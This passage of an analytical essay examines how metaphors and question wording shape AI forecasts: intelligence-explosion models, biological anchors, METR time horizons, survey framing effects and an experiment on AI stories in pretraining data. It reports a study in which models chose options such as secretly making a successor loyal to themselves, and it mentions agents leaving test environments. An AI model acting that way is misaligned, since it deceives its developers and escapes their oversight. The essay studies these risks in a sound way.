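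Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists "wishful mnemonics", McDermott's phrase for naming what programs do after human abilities, among four fallacies that lead AI researchers to make overconfident predictions. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she gave the example of a program that extracts information from texts. It seems natural to say that the program is "reading" them, and then to assume without checking that it does what human readers do.

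Mitchell doesn't think people can simply stop using metaphors for AI. In her 2024 article in *Science*, excerpted in RightsTech's *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024), she repeats the argument that "metaphors are all we have for the moment to circle that black box". In a 2026 interview on the podcast Many Minds, she discussed seven metaphors, including parrots, role players, crowds and a blurry copy of the web. They lead people to expect different things. Someone who thinks of an AI as a parrot probably won't fear that it will take over a laboratory, but someone who thinks of it as a role player might expect it to act like a villain.

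LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, describe a practice they call "glosslighting". A researcher or company gives an everyday word a narrow technical definition, uses it in public, where people hear the everyday meaning, and retreats to the narrow definition when someone objects. This counts as glosslighting even if the speaker doesn't intend to deceive anyone, as long as the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward use of the word.

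One of their examples is "chain of thought", a method in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" introduced the method but, despite its title, left open whether the model was "actually 'reasoning'". Another example is "introspection". In one technical definition, a model introspects if it can correctly report a fact about itself that a stronger model can't work out, even with access to the first model's training data. That would be an interesting discovery, but most people mean much more than that by introspection.

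A word with two meanings does no harm to an argument that uses only one of them. People say that computers have "memory" without expecting them to recall the past as humans do. An argument fails when a forecaster proves a premise using a word's weaker sense and draws a conclusion using the stronger one. Suppose a company shows that its models are better "aligned" each year, in the sense that they follow instructions more reliably and refuse more harmful requests. This doesn't show that a superintelligence built the same way would share human values. A pessimist can make the same mistake by concluding, from a "misaligned" model that cheated on a coding test, that an AI would be hostile to humanity.

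LaCroix and colleagues rely on the wording of papers and headlines, so they show that both meanings are available, but not how many readers confuse them. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) recommend describing AI systems by the particular capacities they have demonstrated. This is a good rule for a single claim about a model, and the removal test extends it to a whole forecast.

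### The removal test

To apply the removal test, restate a forecast without its metaphor and see whether the conclusion still follows. The literal replacement should describe something that people could count, measure or observe. If the conclusion no longer follows, the metaphor was supplying a premise, and the forecaster has to state that premise and give evidence for it. (The substitution test, by contrast, keeps the data and changes the metaphor to see whether people's forecasts change.)

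A forecast that fails the test may still be true, and if its metaphor is constitutive in Boyd's sense, a literal version may not exist yet. In that case the forecaster can keep the metaphor but should be less confident. The test is aimed at the kind of article that says AI will "certainly cause Y because it is just like X". *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) criticises such articles but does not object to metaphors as aids to intuition.

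Some forecasts can easily be stated without their metaphors. "Neural network" began as a comparison with brain cells, and "learning" as a comparison with what people and animals do. The forecast that larger neural networks which learn from more text will predict text better means that a mathematical function with more adjustable numbers, fitted to more text with more computing, will make smaller errors. In the curve that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020, the model's measured error falls by roughly 11% each time the computing increases tenfold. The comparison with the brain helped people invent these systems, but nobody needs it to use the curve. It becomes part of the forecast only if someone adds that a network with as many connections as a brain will think like one.

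### "Intelligence explosion" as an equation

The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

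An explosion feeds itself, happens very fast and is hard to stop once it has started. Good assumes only that each machine can design a better one. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the machines keep improving for ever, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first improvement. So Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, and the word "explosion" stood in for a missing premise about how large each improvement would be and how quickly it would come.

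Researchers have since supplied that premise as an equation from the economics of growth:

dA/dt = S^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and S is research effort. λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If research effort stays the same and β is above zero, A's percentage growth rate falls as the software improves.

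Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so S grows in proportion to A. Choosing units in which S equals A gives

dA/dt = A^λ · A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of A^(λ−β), which rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β exceeds 1. A's doubling time is proportional to A^(β−λ), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With β = 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before if λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2), and about 7% more if λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8).

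Even when r is above 1, the result may not look much like an explosion. If the first doubling takes a year and r is 1.2, ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take about seven and a half years. They would take ten years with steady doublings and about fourteen with r at 0.8. If the first doubling takes a month, these times are in months instead of years. How sudden the change is therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research at the start, which r doesn't measure.

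The equation also has an odd feature when r is above 1. Since the doublings keep getting shorter, their total length is finite, and A becomes infinite on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He points out that real improvement comes in rounds, because somebody has to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next. If a round can never take less than some minimum time, growth can be extremely fast but can't reach infinity by any date. Ord thinks a plausible path is that progress speeds up as AI shortens the rounds, continues at a fast but steady percentage rate when they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. (He uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate.)

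Several groups have estimated r from the history of AI research by comparing how quickly software improved with how quickly the amount of research grew. Ege Erdil and colleagues used computer chess. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden used computer vision in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used computer vision and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) collects the published figures and adds a new one.

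| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the falling cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the five ranges include 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that such estimates rest on weak data and on models that may have the wrong form, and they call for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is more hopeful about the evidence. It concludes that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, though it says the data are limited.

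The equation also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu consider in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If extra thinking is a poor substitute for experiments, r above 1 is not enough for progress to accelerate without limit. β would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the software improves. But in that case a constant number of human researchers could cause the same acceleration without help from AI. Nobody knows how good a substitute thinking is, or whether the necessary experiments will get larger as the models do.

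### Copies of a model as researchers

With the equation, a forecaster can replace the word "explosion" with the claim that r is above 1, which others can check. Critics can then dispute the estimate of r instead of the metaphor. But setting S equal to A still relies on one comparison, because it treats extra copies of a model as extra researchers.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden make what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, in which 30,000 expert-level AIs become the equivalent of 30 million "AI researchers". Taken literally, this means that the same chips would do much more of the same kind of work. The word "researchers" adds the claim that this work would contribute as much as millions of extra people would.

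This may be nearly right for tasks that people can divide up, such as searching a large program for errors. It is much less plausible for choosing what to investigate. Tadepalli points out that, if quantity can always replace quality, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots, so the thousandth copy may add even less than the thousandth student. The parameter λ allows for duplicated effort, but the historical estimates of r come from years when people did most of the research, and people differ from one another more than copies do.

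For the same reason, Ord says that such equations describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He adds that they may be a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Neither possibility follows from r alone. He also notes that even a system with unlimited computing might do badly at tasks where nobody has a clean way to grade the answers.

Tadepalli's alternative model shows how small a part the comparison can play. It divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two quantities. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of work it does on them for a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough,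 which means the returns for each must exceed 1. In the main calculation, they are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency.

The uncertainty is large, though. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. He says the data are too noisy to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. The efficiency figure was the lower of the two in 80% of runs, so whether an explosion occurs may depend mostly on how fast AI gets cheaper to run.

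The comparison with researchers survives in a weaker form, because in the model, doing a single task brilliantly still counts as equivalent to doing it adequately at a low price. Tadepalli admits this and considers it easier to accept for one task than for all of research. That seems right, and it shows that the removal test needn't give a simple pass or fail, since a forecaster can confine a metaphor to the places where it is least likely to mislead.

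### The brain as a unit of computing

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when AI might transform the world. To do this, she estimated how much computing it would take to train a sufficiently capable model with the methods of the day, and when somebody would be able to afford it. Data on chip prices and research budgets could inform the second estimate, but no data existed for the first, so she based it on a comparison with biology.

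One of her "biological anchors" treats training a model as the equivalent of a human childhood. Suppose that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. A person lives through about 10^9 seconds by the age of 32, which gives

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations.

Another anchor treats training as equivalent to evolution and adds up the activity of all the nervous systems in the history of life, which gives about 10^41 operations. Other anchors use the size of the brain or genome to guess how many parameters a model would need. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, such as 5% for the human lifetime and 10% for evolution, and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022 she moved the date to 2040.

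The choice of comparison matters because the evolution anchor is 10^17 times as large as the lifetime anchor. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train the leading models was growing four- or fivefold a year. At that rate, it would take 24 to 28 years to grow from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor.

Cotra's forecast fails the removal test. Without the biological comparisons, it still has a trend in affordable computing, but no amount for the trend to reach, and so no date. Cotra did make the comparisons carefully. The human brain was the only working example of general intelligence she could measure, and she used several comparisons and published their weights so that others could change them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears AI far more than most people do, argued against the method in 2021. He said that the amount of computing the brain uses is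 a poor guide to how much engineers will need, because they won't build intelligence as biology did.

Later events counted against the simplest version of the lifetime comparison. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is about twenty times the figure for a human life up to age 32, and GPT-4 didn't transform the world. Cotra gave this comparison a weight of only 5%, which suggests that she wouldn't have been surprised. The literal half of her method, which uses trends in computing, has held up better. Sarma and colleagues say that these trends have real predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware, but they want independent researchers to test the influential forecasts that use them as rigorously as scientists test climate models. They report that forecasts of this kind now centre on the 2030s.

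### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, seems more literal because METR timed skilled people on the tasks. Tadepalli reports that the horizon doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days when measured from 2023. These figures describe a set of software and research tasks. The horizon becomes a metaphor when somebody says that a model with a forty-hour horizon is like an employee a manager can leave alone for a week.

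Without the employee metaphor, the claim is that the model succeeds on about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person forty hours. It doesn't follow that the model can do a week of anyone's job, because jobs include work that the test leaves out, and few managers would be happy with an employee who failed about half the time.

Ord compares the time horizon to a standard measure in engineering, the average time a machine runs before it fails. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong in each hour's worth of a task will complete half of the tasks that take a person 69 hours. If that chance falls to 0.5%, the improvement can be accurately described as a doubling of the horizon to 138 hours or as a rise in the success rate on one-hour tasks from 99% to 99.5%. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity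 or the ability to learn from a few examples. METR's test couldn't measure a horizon that long anyway, because its longest tasks take about 16 hours.

Tadepalli's model depends on human hours too. To estimate how fast AI takes over research tasks, it assumes that an AI system can do every task up to a certain length, its horizon, and none beyond it. The main estimate is that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains for people. Varying the input for how common long tasks are across its plausible range gives about 30% to 73%. If some short tasks stay difficult for AI, such as judging whether an idea is worth a month of work, the estimate could be wrong in a way that this range doesn't cover.

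The scenario *AI 2027* used two methods to forecast when an AI would code better than the best engineers, and one of them measured tasks in human hours. The forecasters extended METR's trend to the length of task that they thought such an AI would need to handle. They gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the last. On this curve, any number of doublings would take at most ten times as long as the first.

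In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He objected that the forecasters had given little justification for the shape of this curve and that it fitted METR's past data poorly. The shape matters because, on an accelerating curve, the ability of today's models has surprisingly little effect on the forecast date. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and the target is a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. A model that starts with a horizon of 15 minutes reaches the target in about 31 months, and one that starts at one second, 900 times shorter, reaches it in about 43. If every doubling took five months, they would take about 47 and 96 months.

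The forecasters expected acceleration because a worker who can carry out a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year one, whereas going from an hour to two hours may require several. This is a fair point about people and might be true of AI, but it is another comparison, not a measurement. METR's more recent figures support the forecasters a little, because the doublings have become faster since 2023. But a single increase in pace would explain that as well as continued acceleration would, and the two possibilities lead to very different dates.

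*AI 2027* also forecasts what happens after AI takes over coding. Tadepalli groups this "takeoff forecast" with the models that treat research as a single quantity, so the comparison between copies and researchers matters there too. But he acknowledges that his own model omits a prominent part of that forecast, an AI with better judgment than any human about what to research. A critic who rejects the idea that a thousand copies equal a thousand researchers still has to explain why one such AI couldn't speed up research on its own.

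## Experiments on whether wording and stories change forecasts and systems

The substitution test examines how people respond to different metaphors or wordings, whereas the removal test examines an argument. In a substitution test, the experimenter has to assign the metaphors or wordings at random, because otherwise a difference between two groups' forecasts could come from the people in them rather than the words.

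AI researchers have taken something close to this test several times since 2016, because the best-known survey of their forecasts has included more than one wording of some questions.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the survey. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues took part. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the respondents' averaged forecast reaches a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" in 2047 and of "full automation of labour" in 2116, the two dates that Sarma and colleagues quoted. The first term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second means that they can do the same for every occupation.

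Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should beat them at every occupation. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be close together, but researchers in the 2016 and 2022 surveys put them more than 60 years apart. In the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents, researchers gave an even chance of automating all occupations within 122 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

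The two questions differ in more than one word, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of replacing "tasks" with "occupations". Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had tried to think of a job that machines would take over last. Picturing a surgeon at work may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap.

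Another part of the survey comes closer to a clean test. The organisers gave a random half of the respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked in how many years high-level machine intelligence would become that likely. They gave the other half fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asked how likely it was by the end of each. Both groups got the same definition. Respondents who supplied years put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away.

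The analysts' choices affect the dates too. Each respondent gives only three points, each pairing a year with a probability, so analysts have to fit a curve to each respondent's points and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. If one respondent is certain that machines will reach the milestone in 2035 and another is certain that they will reach it in 2135, averaging their probabilities gives 50% for the whole century in between, and the "50% date" could be any year in it.

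### The chance of extinction

The survey's organisers also randomly assigned each respondent one of three questions about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 2024 preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reports the answers.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
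| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

AI advances could cause extinction through loss of control, but also in other ways, such as a malicious person using an obedient model. Extinction from loss of control therefore can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, but researchers who read about loss of control gave higher estimates. With groups of this size, a gap of 3.2 points between the means would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern with far fewer people.

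The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this kind of error in the 1980s. Their subjects judged a woman called Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because the added detail fit what they had read about her. Mentioning loss of control may have a similar effect, by giving researchers a story that leads to extinction. But some researchers may instead have read the question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* people lost control, and a higher answer to that would be reasonable.

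Grace and colleagues call the three sets of answers "mostly consistent", which is fair when individual answers vary so much. Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect in a 2023 study of college graduates. When they first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, roughly the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 15 million.

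In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doubts that her respondents wrote 5% when they meant a minuscule number. Anyone rounding a tiny number to a whole percentage would surely have written 0 or 1, and researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who hadn't. She adds that Karger's effect has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that nobody has shown that the answers it produces are more reliable. The lightning example makes people think of tiny numbers, just as a percentage scale makes them think of whole ones.

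Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes AI researchers who think the framing of the survey's questions tilted the results towards alarm. An open question did produce less alarming answers in a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, where only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This doesn't refute the higher figures, because somebody can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about misinformation, but it does show that few researchers raise the subject unprompted. AI Impacts, which ran the first survey, can reply that its invitation doesn't mention risk, and that respondents who said they had hardly thought about superhuman machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else.

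Comparisons between surveys are harder to interpret than comparisons within one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a reworded version of the extinction question. But these people had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they picked a range from a list instead of typing a number, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effects of the other changes.

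### A later wave, and why the best wording is unknown

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the analysts used answers from 1,580 researchers. The date for every task moved to 2042 and the date for every occupation to 2098, so they were still 56 years apart. The median answer to the general question about extinction rose from 5% to 10%.

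That rise is as large as the gap between the two wordings in 2023, but a change of wording can't explain it, because the organisers keep their questions almost identical from one wave to the next. People who object to the survey's framing therefore have a stronger case against its levels than against its trends. A low response rate weakens the evidence for the trend, since only 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, compared with 15% in 2023. The organisers also think the sample contains too few people from the leading companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to.

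If changing a survey question's wording changes the forecast date, there is good reason to trust any single date less, but no reason to move it in a particular direction. At least one of the dates must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, and their average needn't be closer to the truth. A critic who uses the gap between 2047 and 2116 to argue that powerful AI must be far off makes the same mistake as a futurist who quotes only 2047, since the true date could be earlier than both.

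Finding out which wording produces better forecasts requires comparing them with events, and the survey already provides some of the data. Respondents also forecast 39 narrower milestones, half of them with fixed years and half with fixed probabilities. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. In November 2026 Claude, guided by a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, about 24 years ahead of the forecast. Fixed probabilities generally produce earlier dates, so that format was probably closer on this milestone. Showing that it does better in general would require scoring many milestones, including ones that researchers expected early and that still haven't happened.

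### Crime as a beast or a virus

Other experiments change a metaphor rather than the format of a question. The best-known example is not about AI. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison and say what the city should do. All the reports gave the same statistics, but some called crime a beast and others called it a virus. In one experiment, where that word was the only difference, 71% of those who read about a beast proposed more enforcement, such as police and prisons, compared with 54% of those who read about a virus. When asked what had influenced them, most people pointed to the statistics and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

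Three years later Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers reported four experiments. They added a version of the text with no metaphor and removed other metaphors that might have supported the main one. In two of the experiments they also asked people for their views before showing them the text. Whether the text called crime a beast or a virus made no difference. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, even when the text used no metaphor.

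In the 2011 experiments, people wrote their own solutions. Steen's participants instead judged a list of measures, as people had in Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2013 follow-up. A metaphor might affect which idea comes to mind first and matter less when people can see all the options. Thibodeau and Boroditsky responded in 2015 with new experiments in which they found the effect again, and argued that public opinion about crime had shifted in the meantime.

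So metaphors probably influence reasoning in some conditions, but the effect is fragile enough that careful researchers can fail to find it. Critics therefore can't assume that words like "explosion" or "species" have changed a forecast. Experiments also need a literal version like Steen's. Without one, an experimenter can compare two metaphors but can't tell whether either changes what people would have thought anyway.

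### Metaphors for AI

Several teams have varied the description of an AI system and measured what people thought of it. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people use a chatbot that a person was secretly operating. The team first compared the chatbot to a character such as a toddler, a wry teenager or an experienced butler. The operators didn't know which description each person had seen, so it didn't affect how they replied. People who expected less competence liked the chatbot better afterwards. But in a later part of the study, people who hadn't used the chatbot were keener to try one that sounded competent. A description that suggests competence can therefore attract people who then like the chatbot less.

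Two years later, Markus Langer and colleagues tested the effect of plain labels in two studies, with 397 and 622 participants. Whether the researchers called a decision-making system an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence" affected how complex participants thought it was and how much they trusted it.

In a 2024 study, Nanna Inie, Emily Bender and two colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of invented products, some in human terms and some with those terms removed. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms, though the effect varied with the type of product and with age. Bender and Inie have both argued that such language misleads the public, and they deserve credit for publishing a result that gives the claim little general support. But the study measured trust, and a description could lead people to believe that a product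 thinks without making them trust it more.

The largest of these experiments, published by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi in 2025, concerned risk. It comprised three preregistered studies with 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, a source of present harms or a benefit. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This counts against the complaint in the title of Ball's article that apocalyptic fantasies distract from AI's real problems, at least in public opinion. The studies don't show whether such stories take up time that politicians would otherwise spend on those problems.

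Readers also learn from a headline that somebody thinks a danger is worth reporting, and becoming more worried may be a sensible response. To isolate the effect of the frame, an experimenter has to keep the information fixed, as Khadpe's team did with the chatbot.

### Stories in the training data

Stories about AI could also change the systems themselves. Language models learn from text that includes science fiction about rebellious machines and essays by safety researchers on how an AI might deceive its makers. A model that has learned to continue such text, and is then told that it is an AI, might behave like the AIs in that text. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner called this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment".

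Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the team filtered out most discussion of AI, along with passages about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced difficult choices. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

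The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a well-behaved and a misaligned option. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is in charge of designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The artificial documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles and similar sources. The team wrote none for the questions drawn from textbooks, so those questions show whether an effect carries over to new situations. The percentages are the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

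| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that bad stories make models worse is weak. The rise from 45% to 51% disappeared on the textbook questions, and both figures are close to the 50% a model would score by choosing at random. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, and the team couldn't afford to train each version several times to see how much results vary by chance.

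After the models had all received the same further training, the one pretrained on stories of bad behaviour made fewer misaligned choices than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the stories only late in pretraining, they found a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, and adding good stories had by far the largest. The benefit carried over to the textbook questions and persisted after further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good stories chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Safety researchers therefore have little reason to stop writing about dangers, but the result does support writing more about AIs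 that handle them well.

Tice and colleagues tested small models on two-option questions. A model could learn which answer a good AI gives to such questions and still behave differently during a long task with real tools, which these models couldn't carry out. The study also left out the reinforcement learning that companies now use heavily. Still, it shows that engineers can measure whether stories matter, as the critics suspected. Tice and colleagues say that essays by Turner, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and by others heavily influenced the work. Most objections in this dispute have not been tested by experiment.

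### Promises that organise investment

A forecast can also change the future through the people who believe it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy and gave the standard example in 1948. Depositors hear a false rumour that a sound bank is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and so cause it to fail. Sociologists of expectations, such as Harro van Lente, study a milder version in technology, where researchers, companies and funders use promises to judge what to work on and what their rivals will be doing.

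The classic case is Moore's law, which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described as a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the period to two years. Chipmakers came to treat the forecast as a schedule. From the 1990s they published joint roadmaps of what factories would need and by when, and equipment suppliers worked to those dates. A company that planned for slower progress expected its competitors to overtake it.

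Belief alone wasn't enough, because it had to be physically possible to make the components smaller and there had to be buyers for the chips. In the 1960s, governments and aircraft makers also firmly expected that passengers would soon routinely fly faster than sound. They spent heavily on supersonic airliners, but airlines flew only 14 Concordes.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI now organises investment in a similar way. He uses "deep hype" for promises too distant and vague for anyone to check now. Drawing on van Lente's work, he says that vague promises also last longer. A company that promises a particular medicine can fail visibly, whereas one that promises general intelligence can redefine it and keep raising money.

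This is a theoretical study of what AGI's promoters say, and it doesn't measure how much money or research would have gone elsewhere without the promise. Its argument fits the word "AGI" better than the forecasts with specific dates that now accompany it, since a claim that models will complete week-long tasks by a given year can be proved false when that year arrives. The curve that relates computing power to a model's error is more like Moore's law, because companies can use it to plan what to build next. Investors' belief in the curve helps pay for the larger models that extend it, but it doesn't determine how well those models work.

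Warnings can also help prevent the events they predict. If a forecast of catastrophe persuades governments to take precautions and the catastrophe doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable at the time. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by saying what they expect if nobody changes course, but no one can fully check that forecast if people do change course.

### A study that would test the frames

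None of these experiments gave forecasters the same evidence about AI under different metaphors and then checked whose forecasts came true. The parts of such a study already exist. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, gave 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters the same hypothetical test results and asked what they would expect to follow. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes asking a standing panel for new forecasts on a question it first asked them in 2025. Epoch AI has scored people's forecasts for 2025 against what happened.

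The missing study would give every participant the same file of evidence, one that critics and futurists both accept as fair. It might cover METR's time horizons, spending on computing power, the spread of AI through several industries, and records of agents leaving their test environments. Each participant would also read one of four introductions. The first would describe AI as a new species, the second as a normal technology and the third as a kind of bureaucracy. Supporters of each frame should write its introduction, to prevent complaints of caricature. The fourth would use only literal descriptions, as Steen's control text did, and its writers would have to apply the removal test to every sentence.

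The organisers would recruit AI researchers, economists, superforecasters, historians and linguists, and assign the introductions at random within each profession. Participants would then give probabilities for events that can be checked within two years, such as METR's estimate for the best model passing a stated length, employment in a given occupation falling by a stated amount, or a government licensing AI companies. They would also estimate the chance of extinction this century. Nobody could score that answer, but the frames might change it.

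Such a study would have to be large. In the 2023 survey, answers to the general question about extinction had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If forecasts vary that much, the number of people needed per frame for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two frames, at the usual 5% threshold, is about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (23 / 5)² ≈ 332.

Four frames would need roughly 1,330 people, about half as many as answered in 2023. A pilot with 18 participants, like METR's, can help improve the questions but can't detect an effect of this size. Before collecting answers, the organisers would publish the questions, the rules for deciding each one, the planned analysis and the scoring method.

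The simplest method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with an event counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who gave 70% to an event that happened scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and someone who gave it 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. The organisers could then see whether the frames changed the forecasts and, if so, which frame's forecasts were more accurate.

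A single round could easily mislead the organisers. If AI advances quickly during those two years, any frame that raises people's estimates of progress will score well, whether or not it helps them to think. The organisers could reduce this problem by including questions where rapid technical progress and slow adoption imply different answers, and by repeating the study with new participants every year. Even then, a good record over two years might not carry over to forecasts about the century. Epoch AI found that people who expected powerful AI by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later, so the results didn't show which group was right about the longer term.

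The study would still be informative about the people in the dispute. If the "new species" introduction raised engineers' estimates of extinction by ten points, the critics would have direct evidence that framing partly shapes technical forecasts. They would have to accept the same conclusion about their own forecasts if the "normal technology" introduction lowered historians' estimates by as much.

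## Whether intelligence is a single quantity that can be extended upward

Forecasts of superintelligence usually treat intelligence as something a system can have more or less of, like height, and assume that AI will keep gaining it after surpassing people. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker thinks this is wrong. His debate with Scott Alexander in the autumn of 2026 shows how far a social scientist's knowledge applies to a dispute about AI.

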